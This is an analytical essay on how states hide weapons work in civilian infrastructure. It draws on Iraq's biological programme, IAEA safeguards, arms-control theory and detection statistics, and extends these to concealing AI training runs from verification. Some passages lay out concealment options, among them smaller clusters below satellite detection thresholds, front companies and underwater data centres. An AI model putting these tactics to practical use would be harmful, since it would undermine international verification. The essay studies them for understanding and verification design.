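# Hiding Military Programmes in Civilian Infrastructure: Effects on Visibility, Delay and Cost

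## Ways a state can hide military work in civilian facilities

In 1990 the Iraqi government took over a foot-and-mouth vaccine factory that a foreign company had built at Al Dawrah, in the suburbs of Baghdad, and used it to make botulinum toxin for weapons. United Nations inspectors began visiting the plant in September 1991 and considered it legitimate until August 1995, when Iraq admitted the plant's past military use. This account comes from the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), the second of two bodies the UN set up to disarm Iraq.

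A vaccine plant of this kind is dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military applications. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), which compares arms control efforts across twenty-four weapon technologies, starts from the premise that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree. Technologies differ in how easily an observer can tell the military use from the civilian one (distinguishability) and how widely the armed forces and the economy use them (integration).

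A covert programme is military work whose existence or purpose a state deliberately hides from someone entitled or motivated to know of it. Sometimes the state needs to hide only the purpose, as Iraq did at Al Dawrah, where anyone could see the building but not what went on inside. Entanglement is the sharing of sites, equipment, staff or supply chains between military and civilian work. It affects how likely outsiders are to find a covert programme, how long the programme takes and how much it costs. These questions have long applied to reactors, chemical works and vaccine plants. They now also apply to commercial data centres, because the chips that train a company's AI models could also train models for an army.

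In writing on nuclear strategy, "entanglement" usually has another meaning. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) uses it for the mixing of nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities, as in early-warning satellites that can serve both conventional and nuclear operations. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have strong reasons to attack American early-warning satellites. Washington might then mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike, or fear that it was losing its chance to limit the damage of a nuclear war by hitting the enemy's nuclear forces. Either reaction could start an unplanned nuclear exchange, even if neither side had hidden anything.

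### Four arrangements

Much of the vocabulary for hidden weapons work comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. Its checks, called safeguards, rest on agreements under which a state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that 190 states were under safeguards that year, 182 of them with comprehensive agreements covering all nuclear material in peaceful activities. In those 182 states, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary*, the agency tries to detect declared material leaving peaceful use, unreported material being handled at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere else in the country. The five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation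 Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) are not required to accept these checks, but voluntarily offer some civilian facilities for inspection. The agency aims to provide credible assurance rather than certainty, and to deter states through the risk of early detection.

Safeguards most directly address diversion from a declared facility. A declared facility is a site its owner has reported to an inspectorate or treaty partner, and diversion means taking material, equipment or capacity from a civilian facility for an undeclared military purpose. For example, the operators of an inspected reactor could irradiate unreported uranium targets in it, then remove them with the plutonium they now contain. The IAEA calls this "misuse" and reserves "diversion" for nuclear material that a state removes from peaceful activities, but both are diversion in the broader sense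 defined here.

A state can also build a secret plant and supply it from the civilian economy. Iraq did so at Al Hakam, a germ-weapons factory in the desert that received fermenters from a veterinary laboratory and bought equipment under the names of other Iraqi organisations. A site that a state keeps secret from inspectors and treaty partners is an undeclared facility. Inspectors find it much harder to confirm that a state has none than to verify the contents of declared sites. In 2024, 137 of the states with comprehensive agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force, which gives the IAEA more information and access to more places. The agency concluded that all nuclear material in 75 of these states remained in peaceful use, Nuclear Engineering International reported. For 61 others, it concluded this only for declared material because it was still evaluating whether undeclared material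 or activities existed.

Building civilian capacity for later conversion requires no military work at first. Conversion time is the time needed to turn civilian capacity or material into a usable military capability. A government might support a civilian drone factory because it could make armed drones in a war. Such a plan is covert only if the government hides its military reason for building. Outsiders can find that reason very hard to establish, and sometimes there was none. Between 1977 and 1983 Iraq greatly expanded its civilian biotechnology, including the vaccine plant at Al Dawrah. UNMOVIC's *Compendium* treats this expansion as a base for the later weapons programme, but links the construction to the ruling party's plan to modernise industry. Convertible capacity is therefore weak evidence that a government intends to convert it.

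Open sharing is the entanglement of military and civilian work without a covert programme. An example is a shipyard that builds warships and merchant vessels side by side, with the knowledge of its customers and foreign governments. Open sharing belongs in the comparison because it can have the same effects on speed and cost as a hidden arrangement, and because a state can hide a secret project inside a yard whose military role is otherwise public.

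A state can change how it hides a site. Al Hakam was a secret plant until May 1991, when Iraq declared it as a civilian facility intended for vaccines or single-cell protein, a feed grown from micro-organisms. After that, inspectors knew where it was, and Iraq deceived them only about its past and its purpose.

### Who is deceived

The same work can be covert to one observer and open to another. A rival state wants to know about it, and an inspectorate is entitled to know under an agreement. The facility's owner may have a contractual or legal claim to know what happens there, and the public may have a political one.

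Iraq deceived several audiences in different ways. Cover names on purchase contracts hid from suppliers where equipment was going. The coalition that fought Iraq in 1991 bombed only one of the five sites that UNMOVIC later connected with the biological programme, and it also bombed a baby-milk factory that it suspected of involvement. Before the first biological inspectors arrived, Iraqi staff cleaned the production sites, removed records, reconfigured equipment and prepared cover stories.

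Even people who worked at Al Dawrah seem to have known only part of what went on there. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, spoke to an assistant manager who had been at the plant since the early 1980s. He recalled that the military industry authority had closed off part of it from July 1990 to July 1991, and that a smell of peptone, a nutrient for growing bacteria, came from that part two or three times a week. He knew that the work was secret. Foreign intelligence services knew much less, since none of them had named the plant to the inspectors as a suspected site.

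An inspectorate can be deceived only where an agreement gives it something to check. When a nuclear-weapon state makes plutonium for warheads outside the facilities it has offered for inspection, it may be hiding the work from a rival, but it is not cheating the IAEA. AI computing is currently closer to this case. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposed international agreements on AI, several of which include on-site inspectors, but none has been adopted. Because no international inspectorate checks AI computing today, a secret military training run would deceive only a rival government, the public or the company that owns the chips.

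Ownership matters more for data centres than it did for Iraq's factories, because the organisation that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. The research group Epoch AI estimates chip ownership and use separately, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers the computing power that developers use, whoever owns it. An army could deceive the owner by renting chips through a front company, or the owner could knowingly take the army's work and help hide it by keeping quiet.

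### Units of AI computing

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar designs, such as Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and inference means running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and as Koopmanschap and Barten note, a treaty could limit either. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does this by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low-precision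 format now common in AI work) by that of the H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure reflects peak performance, and using another number format can give a somewhat different ratio. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents, with the chips alone needing more than 10 gigawatts of power.

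### Visibility, delay and cost

Visibility is the chance that a given observer finds a covert programme, and how long this takes. Observers rely on signatures, the observable traces an activity leaves, such as heat, power use, purchases, particles or staff movements. Time matters as well as chance, because a programme that outsiders are nearly certain to find eventually may still succeed if they find it too late. Al Dawrah escaped notice for about five years and was exposed only by Iraq's own admission.

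Delay is the time from the decision to seek a capability until the state can use it. Conversion time is one part of this, and a state may also have to construct buildings, buy equipment and train people. Cost includes the money spent, the civilian output lost and the penalties if the programme comes to light. Because the penalties are uncertain, a planner would weigh them by the chance of being caught:

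expected cost = money spent + value of lost civilian output + (probability of being caught × penalty)

Spending alone can understate the losses from hiding a weapons programme in a civilian plant. UNMOVIC thought Iraq's whole biological programme had probably cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions for the chemical and missile programmes. But the months of toxin production at Al Dawrah also stopped the manufacture of a vaccine against a disease endemic in Iraq. In 1996, after Iraq's admission, disarmament work permanently disabled the plant's air-handling system, which damaged a civilian asset too.

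Most ways of improving one of these quantities make another worse. For example, a slower programme gives outsiders more chances to find it. As an illustration, if they had a 10 per cent chance of finding it in any year, independently of earlier years, the chance that it stayed secret would be 59 per cent over five years and 35 per cent over ten. But working quickly can also attract attention. Iraq built Al Hakam between March and December 1988, and the speed of construction was among the features that made inspectors suspicious when they first saw the site in 1991.

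Using an existing civilian facility can reduce delay, because the building and equipment are already there and have an innocent explanation. It also places the work near people who are not meant to know about it, and data centres need many such people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, lists AI researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware vendors among the people inspectors could interview to uncover an undeclared site. A state can reduce the risk of discovery by sealing off part of a facility or replacing its staff, but doing so takes money or time, or reduces civilian output.

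A state can make AI training less visible at any given time by using a smaller cluster, but the training then takes longer. A run that occupies 10,000 H100-equivalents for one month would occupy 1,000 for about ten months, if the smaller cluster worked equally efficiently. The larger cluster draws about 10 megawatts and the smaller about one. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find undisguised data centres above 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. The smaller cluster would, however, have to stay hidden for about nine months longer.

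Concealment can also add both cost and delay. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. It finds this technically feasible but slow and expensive, mainly because large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is extremely difficult underwater. The option would make sense only for a state that valued concealment above cost and performance, and its appeal would still depend on what other hiding places the state had.

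## Why some shared technologies are harder to police than others

How well a civilian facility can hide military work depends partly on the technology. Al Dawrah could pass for an ordinary vaccine plant, but a shipyard would struggle to disguise a battleship as a freighter. Vaynman and Volpe developed a theory of how such differences affect arms control, meaning negotiated limits on weapons. The theory does not directly predict how often covert programmes succeed, but it is relevant because whatever makes treaty violations hard to detect also helps hide secret programmes that no treaty covers.

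### The trade-off between transparency and security

The theory builds on an earlier argument about why states make so few arms control agreements, even though agreements could save both sides money they spend on arms races. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) consider the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can show that it is complying by allowing inspections. But inspectors also see things they were not sent to check, so a visit to confirm that a military base holds no banned weapons can also show an enemy how to attack the base.

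Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Leaving aside the lower weight that states give to future gains, the first state has reason to keep an agreement only if

chance of losing the agreement × value of the agreement ≥ (chance of arming successfully × gain from being armed) − cost of arming

The agreement is valuable because it avoids an arms race or war, and the monitoring state can offer these savings as a reward for compliance. A state that cheats loses the reward if monitors catch it, and also if it succeeds, because its new weapons then become known. Suppose, for example, that a secret effort has a 10 per cent chance of success in a given period, and that monitors have a 30 per cent chance of noticing an effort that has not yet succeeded. The cheating state then has a 37 per cent chance of losing the agreement, or 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.3). If better monitoring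 raises the chance of noticing to 80 per cent, this rises to 82 per cent and cheating becomes much less attractive.

If inspections exposed nothing else, some imperfect level of monitoring would always be enough, even where a cheat could quickly gain a decisive weapon. But inspections may also expose military secrets. Beyond some level of openness, the monitoring state would gain more by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned, so the inspected state will not open up that far. An agreement that relies on inspections is therefore possible only if

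least monitoring that deters cheating ≤ most monitoring that the inspected state can safely allow

When spies and satellites provide enough monitoring by themselves, states do not need inspections and the trade-off does not arise. Only one side can arm in the basic model, but Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both can.

Iraq is one of Coe and Vaynman's examples. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed some inspections, nearly always at sensitive sites such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Full access would have shown that the weapons were gone, but it would also have helped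 his enemies reach him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. If Coe and Vaynman are right, refusing inspectors access to a site that holds other secrets is weak evidence of a covert programme.

### Judging a technology

Vaynman and Volpe's two dimensions, distinguishability and integration, affect opposite sides of the second inequality. When military and civilian uses look alike, monitors need more access to tell them apart, so low distinguishability raises the minimum monitoring needed to deter cheating. When a technology is used throughout the armed forces and the economy, each inspection exposes more unrelated information, so high integration lowers the maximum monitoring a state can safely allow.

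Vaynman and Volpe use four attributes to judge how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian uses are. Physical characteristics include size and other visible features. Warships of the 1920s had large guns and heavy armour that merchant ships lacked, while some biological agents are microscopic whatever their use. The development pathway is the equipment and methods used to make the technology. Plants that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the civilian and military pathways overlap until a late stage. Deployment patterns are where and how people use the technology. In the 1970s, American and Soviet space rockets flew from above-ground launch centres, while missiles sat in underground silos at isolated ranges. The fourth attribute is conversion speed. A transport helicopter is hard to convert into a gunship because recoil and blast can damage or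 destabilise an airframe not built to withstand them.

Integration covers the range of tasks for which people use a technology and the cost of making and deploying one more unit, since cheap technologies spread. Vaynman and Volpe score integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. Artillery, for example, is common in armies but has few civilian uses apart from avalanche control. Integration differs from entanglement, because a state could hide bomb work in a power reactor even though nuclear technology has few uses overall.

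Integration matters because an inspection can expose secrets beyond the weapons it is meant to find. Inspectors checking a commercial drone factory for armed drones might also learn how many other military drones the country could build, which could help an enemy choose targets. They might see the design of an advanced power system that a foreign competitor would like to copy. An inspection of an enrichment plant, by contrast, reveals very little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

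Both scores rest on judgement. The researchers weigh the attributes in each case and settle on "high" or "low", without a formula.

### Four combinations

Long-range missiles became easy to recognise and narrow in use, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call the permissive zone. In 1964 the superpowers tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962, but the Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States asked for extensive inspections and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger, while missiles increasingly stood in hardened silos. American negotiators stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed limits in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

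Nuclear technology also has few uses, but its civilian and military forms are hard to tell apart until a state starts making a weapon. A senior American official said in 1967 that outsiders could often find nuclear facilities on their own but usually could not tell what happened inside them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 therefore relied on inspections, which states could accept because inspectors at a reactor learn little about other military forces. West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they raised no security concerns beyond the civilian nuclear programme.

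The difficulty is reversed for aircraft and warships. They are easy to recognise, but inspectors who visit airbases and shipyards can learn about many other things. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited large warships without inspections. Shipyards built these ships in the open over several years, and Coe and Vaynman report that the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new battleship before long. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe allowed inspections of combat aircraft, but restricted when and where they could take place.

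When a technology is widespread and its military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, the inspections needed to verify an agreement would expose more than states can accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this the dead zone, and they place drones, cyber weapons and space systems in it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and American negotiators could not find a way to show that it wasn't one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might disclose too much about American military and civilian space systems.

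Drones entered the dead zone in 2006, when the US Federal Aviation Administration issued its first commercial licence for them. Until then, almost all capable drones were military. A group of states agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of drones above certain range and payload limits, but by 2012 the restrictions covered only 7 per cent of drone systems. Cyber weapons have never been controlled even to this extent. According to Vaynman and Volpe, Russia repeatedly proposed a treaty, which the United States opposed, and United Nations members accepted a set of non-binding norms in 2021.

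A victor can demand inspections that no state would accept voluntarily. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to separate military from civilian production in Germany, where many of the 7,000 factories could do both. The firm Rheinmetall made artillery under the guise of railway work, according to a history that Vaynman and Volpe cite, and inspectors had to make repeated surprise visits to check for secret conversion. Coe and Vaynman found in diplomatic records that British and French officials nonetheless thought the supervision worked.

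### The test and its weak points

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on a qualitative data set of 24 technologies, meant to cover every kind of weapon or weapon platform that states have used in the modern era. They started from existing lists of military technologies and checked their own list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They left out components, such as microprocessors, and technologies that only support, improve or help to produce weapons. Five of the 24 technologies changed enough over time to need two entries, which makes 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored both dimensions, examined any negotiations and rated how well the outcome supported the theory.

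| Combination | Episodes | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise, narrow use (permissive zone) | 2 | 2 strong |
| Hard to recognise, narrow use | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Easy to recognise, widespread use | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Hard to recognise, widespread use (dead zone) | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

Support for the theory was rated strong in 23 episodes, and no episode was found to contradict it. Airships, railcars and torpedoes were rated neutral because victors had imposed the limits on defeated countries, so technology may have mattered little. Early firearms and hypersonic vehicles were also rated neutral, because states had other reasons not to want an agreement. Only biotechnology after 1953 was rated moderate. The Biological Weapons Convention exists even though the technology is in the dead zone, but it has no system for verifying compliance.

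The total of 23 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The prediction of "modest prospects" for the two mixed combinations fits both success and failure, so the failed missile freeze of 1964 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty both count as strong support. The prediction of the best prospects rests on two cases, both from the space and missile competition of the Cold War. Motor vehicles also count as strong support for the dead zone, but the listed outcome is that no agreements exist, with no failed attempt, so states may never have wanted to limit them.

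The coding may also not be independent of the outcomes. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and biotechnology after 1953 the same scores, rating both as hard to recognise, narrow in military use and widespread in civilian use. Yet they put biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the narrow technologies. Chemical technology is the only one with a mixed integration score that they treat as narrow. They justify this by saying that chemical weapons had a niche role in armed forces, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. The placements match what happened, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has intrusive inspections and would have been a serious counterexample if chemical technology had been placed in the dead zone.

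Aircraft are another doubtful case. Vaynman and Volpe code military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones throughout the period from 1903 to 2020. Coe and Vaynman, however, cite British officials between the wars who saw only a narrow line between commercial and military aviation, and an American decision not to seek direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. On that reading, interwar aircraft belong in the dead zone. The failure of the talks would still fit the theory, but the disagreement shows how much the coding depends on the coder, particularly as Vaynman worked on both studies. The codings and the outcomes also rest partly on the same evidence. Vaynman and Volpe instruct researchers to consider whether people at the time worried about telling military from civilian uses, and such worries often appear in the same negotiating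 records that document the outcome.

### Politics and better monitoring

Politics might explain much of the same pattern, if governments reach agreements when they are frightened or see something to gain. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, links Cold War agreements to a fear of catastrophe that becomes harder to generate the longer nuclear weapons go unused. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that successful agreements served several purposes at once, including national advantage.

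The best evidence against a purely political explanation is that the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements on missiles but not on anti-satellite weapons during the same period, a difference that general hostility cannot easily explain. They signed the SALT II missile agreement in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were stalling and several months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. They concluded further missile treaties in 1987 and 1991, but failed again on anti-satellite weapons in between.

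A government might oppose limits on a technology because it values that technology. The United States valued its shuttle, and Coe and Vaynman note Maurer's finding that it favoured limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union had the advantage. A government with such motives could still blame verification in public, so official complaints do not prove that verification was the real obstacle. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to obtain it cheaply, and that good enough monitoring would answer the objections of domestic hawks. But politics also affects whether agreements last. Political changes in Germany and Japan led both countries to abandon the naval limits in the 1930s, although battleships had not become easier to hide. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology has a separate effect when other things are equal, and the paired Cold War talks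 support this claim.

Better monitoring can also make an agreement possible without any change in the weapon. In Coe and Vaynman's model, better intelligence and a more recognisable weapon have the same effect, because both raise the chance that a state will catch a cheat without inspections. The two studies differ on which mattered for missiles. Coe and Vaynman credit improved satellites for the success of the first SALT talks. Vaynman and Volpe point out that American satellites could already see the launch sites in the early 1960s. When American analysts could finally tell the two programmes apart in 1971, they cited differences in the rockets and facilities, which is good evidence that the missiles had changed. But the agreement still required counting the silos, which satellites made possible, so it probably depended on both developments.

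Monitoring can also improve by revealing less about permitted weapons. In talks on intermediate-range missiles in the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not safely accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could identify banned missiles leaving the factory without exposing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman argue that this narrower approach, along with a Soviet reassessment of the risks, led to the 1987 treaty.

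### Predictions about AI

Vaynman and Volpe apply the theory to AI in their conclusion, although it is not among the 24 technologies. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, because any sign of the intended use would lie deep in the code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. States would probably refuse, since even limited information about their algorithms could reveal something about other weapons and commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe therefore predict that efforts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They suggest that states instead focus on how others use AI, not on whether they develop or possess it. The drawback is that a state could respond only after the damage had occurred.

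This prediction extrapolates from five dead-zone episodes, one of which produced a treaty. It also concerns AI systems more than the hardware that trains them. In a separate list of excluded technologies, Vaynman and Volpe score semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would also put them in the dead zone. They warn against treating the lack of treaties on such technologies as evidence for the theory, because states have had little reason to limit them. That would change if governments came to see large training runs as dangerous.

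The prediction also depends on a state having to expose its algorithms to show what it is doing. A check that confirmed how a data centre was using its chips without revealing the code would relax this constraint, much as the missile sensor did. States could also avoid having to tell military from civilian use by limiting both. Coe and Vaynman observe that the interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all mechanised vehicles, which would have made violations easier to detect but deprived the civilian economy of cars and lorries. A cap on all large AI training runs would likewise make violations easier to detect, but it would also restrict civilian developers.

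## Visibility: how likely and how soon a hidden programme is found

Civilian cover helps hide a covert programme by making its purchases, buildings and technical staff look innocent, but it also brings inspectors, suppliers, employees and foreign partners close enough to notice that something is wrong.

Alex Bollfrass compared how American, British and German intelligence agencies tracked foreign nuclear programmes during the Cold War. He reported in Good Authority that the agencies were more likely to misjudge programmes that produced nuclear energy, but that their assessments tended to be better where IAEA inspections were stricter. He argues that inspectors make secret weapons work much harder to conceal, even when they check only the accounts of open sites. Both findings are correlations, and states that accept strict inspections may have less to hide.

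Agencies were also less accurate about programmes that relied heavily on imports, although supply chains might seem easy to follow. A foreign supplier may know more about a programme than a rival's spies do, but have a commercial reason to keep quiet. Bollfrass (2021), in *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, found that West Germany, which supplied Argentina's first nuclear power reactor, understood Argentine nuclear capabilities well despite collecting less intelligence than the United States or Britain. But its interest in selling more nuclear technology tended to outweigh its worries about proliferation.

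Agreements can mislead observers too. India had promised its suppliers that it would use their nuclear equipment only for peaceful purposes, so American, British and German analysts assumed it would not use the equipment to make an explosive. In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor and described the test as a peaceful explosion. A later American review found that a few reports had indicated India's intentions, but that analysts had paid them little attention.

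### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a country has 1,000 factories that could hide weapons work, and two of them do. An intelligence agency has a test that flags 90 per cent of military sites and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. On average it will flag 1.8 of the two military sites and about 20 of the 998 civilian ones. The agency then has about 22 suspects, of which only about 8 per cent are military:

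(2 × 0.9) ÷ [(2 × 0.9) + (998 × 0.02)] = 1.8 ÷ 21.76 ≈ 8%

The test is fairly accurate, but civilian sites are so much more common than military ones that most alarms are false. The test also has a 19 per cent chance of missing at least one of the two military sites, if its errors at the two are independent.

Good cover makes the problem worse because weapons plants look more like civilian ones. If the test flagged 10 per cent of civilian sites because of this resemblance, the agency would have about 102 suspects, fewer than 2 per cent of them military.

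A second test that was as accurate as the first, with independent errors, would narrow the 22 suspects to about two, each with an 80 per cent chance of being military. But two tests that both looked for the same dual-use equipment would tend to be wrong about the same factories, so an agency gains more by combining different kinds of evidence, such as site visits and purchase records.

### How long a secret lasts

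If outsiders have the same chance *p* of finding a programme each year, independently of earlier years, the chance that they find it within *t* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

If a hidden programme has a 15 per cent chance of being found each year, it has an even chance of being found within about 4.3 years (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.85). A three-year programme would finish undetected 61 per cent of the time, and an eight-year one 27 per cent of the time.

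In practice the yearly chance of discovery varies, because some programmes are better hidden than others. Suppose that half of all programmes face a 25 per cent chance each year and half face a 5 per cent chance. The average is 15 per cent at first. But outsiders find the badly hidden programmes sooner, so the average falls to about 10 per cent among those still secret after five years. A third of all programmes would still be hidden after ten years, compared with a fifth if every programme faced a 15 per cent chance. The chance can also change suddenly when inspectors arrive or an insider talks.

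### Al Hakam

Al Hakam, the germ-weapons plant that Iraq began building in 1988, was operating before January 1991, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). It had therefore served its military purpose within three years, before UN inspectors reached Iraq.

After Iraq declared the Al Hakam site in 1991, its officials told inspectors that the plant made single-cell protein for chicken feed and grew a bacterium that farmers use as an insecticide. They presented samples as proof. According to the Middle East Policy Council, the samples were professionally made and the inspectors had no obvious reason to doubt the story. The staff were also consistent with a civilian plant. The Iraq Survey Group later found that engineers who had worked on the protein lines at Al Hakam had also designed legitimate seed-purification plants.

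The first UN disarmament body, the Special Commission (UNSCOM), visited Al Hakam and several other biological sites during its early inspections. It noted that some had dual-use capabilities but, according to the United Nations (2003), found "no conclusive evidence" linking them to past weapons work. FAS notes, however, that some of Al Hakam's design features were unnecessary for making animal feed, and that concern had long centred on the site's original purpose rather than its current use.

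Import records helped to break the cover story. In autumn 1994 UNSCOM tried to draw up a material balance of the equipment and growth media (nutrients for growing micro-organisms) that Iraq had acquired. In simplified form, such a balance is

unexplained amount = amount acquired − amount used for declared purposes − amount remaining

Inspectors cannot tell from an unexplained amount of material where it went, but the state has to account for it. That is harder than explaining a single factory. A feed plant has a plausible reason to buy growth media, but the explanations for every purchase must also add up to a national total that inspectors can compare with suppliers' records.

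According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the 2003 war, the review strengthened UNSCOM's suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant and that other sites were involved. Inspections and interviews added evidence, and UNSCOM concluded that Iraq's biological declarations were fundamentally wrong. In 1995 Iraq admitted that Al Hakam had been its main plant for making biological weapons agents, and UNSCOM then decided to destroy it.

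This was about four years after Iraq had declared the site. The records gave the inspectors strong grounds for suspicion but did not prove what the plant had made. The method also depends on suppliers. The United Nations (1999) reported that UNSCOM was still waiting in 1999 for several governments to answer questions about what Iraq had bought for its weapons programmes.

Iraq's deception influenced later judgements of its civilian industry. Before the 2003 invasion, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* claimed that Iraq had expanded its chemical and biological infrastructure "under the cover of civilian production", and cited the extensive concealment discovered after the 1991 war. Past deception was a sound reason to be more suspicious of Iraqi factories. But ambiguous evidence is more likely to convince analysts who already think a site is probably military, and American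 intelligence greatly exaggerated Iraq's weapons programmes.

### Two alarms in 1998

On 20 August 1998, after bombings at two American embassies in East Africa, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan with cruise missiles. American officials said that soil collected near the factory contained EMPTA, a precursor of the nerve agent VX. Rouhi (1999) reported in *Analytical credibility* that this was the only physical evidence they cited and that they released no details of it. The journalist Roy Gutman writes, in a passage reproduced by 911plus, that a CIA operative took a single sample from across the road and that the State Department's intelligence bureau strongly doubted the evidence. Even a correct analysis of that soil would not have shown that the factory made the chemical.

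The case for the strike therefore depended heavily on other intelligence. A declassified American paper held by the Clinton Library (2026) links the factory's owner to Osama bin Laden through shared associates, and links factory officials to Iraq. It also reports that a few intelligence sources denied that the owner had any link to bin Laden.

This disagreement mattered because, with a test as accurate as the one in the earlier example, a positive result raises a one-in-500 suspicion to only about 8 per cent, but a one-in-five suspicion to about 92 per cent. The sample was strong evidence only if the test was reliable and other intelligence had already made the factory a serious suspect.

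Doubts grew after the strike. Democracy Now!'s *Empta* reported in August 1998 that the US government had given different reasons at different times, and that experts disputed its claims about the chemical. Sudan denied having any chemical weapons and, according to EBSCO, suggested it might ask the United Nations to inspect the site. The New York Review of Books describes later court testimony as partly corroborating the claim that al-Qaeda worked on chemical weapons in Khartoum, but that work need not have involved Al-Shifa. The public evidence makes a false alarm more likely than a hidden weapons plant, but it does not settle the question.

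In 1998 American officials feared that a huge underground site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea belonged to a nuclear weapons programme that the country had agreed to freeze. According to the Arms Control Association, North Korea said the site related to national security but was not nuclear. NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility* reports that North Korean officials initially said the site stored food, and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported that twelve hours of talks in November 1998 failed to secure acceptable access.

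The two governments agreed on visits in March 1999. A team of fourteen Americans inspected the site from 20 to 22 May, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). They found a large, empty and unfinished tunnel complex. FAS reports that the U.S. government concluded that the site's size and layout made it unsuitable for a plutonium production reactor, and that it was not well designed for separating plutonium from used fuel. The U.S. State Department's *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) said that a second team found the site unchanged a year later.

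The absence of equipment alone would not have ruled out a nuclear purpose. The U.S. State Department noted that construction had not yet reached the stage when relevant equipment would be expected. The site's size and layout were better evidence, because North Korea could have removed equipment during the six months after the failed talks but could hardly have turned finished rooms back into bare rock. Critics pointed out that North Korea could still convert the site later.

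Kumchang-ri also supports Coe and Vaynman's view that a refusal of access is weak evidence of a covert programme, since North Korea at first refused access to an empty site. Gaining access took months of negotiation, after which North Korea received about 600,000 tons of food aid. But the United States learned much more about Kumchang-ri by visiting than it had about Al-Shifa before destroying it.

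### How accurate intelligence has been

Researchers disagree about whether overestimates or underestimates of weapons programmes are more common. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount's *Misestimation* (2014) studied American failures to predict nuclear weapons programmes. An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), covered 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. It found that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or judged them correctly, mainly for reasons related to policy. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports that in 2010 Montgomery counted nine of the 16 cases as overestimates, including Libya, North Korea and Iran. Montgomery argued, for example, that American warnings about North Korea became more ominous as relations worsened.

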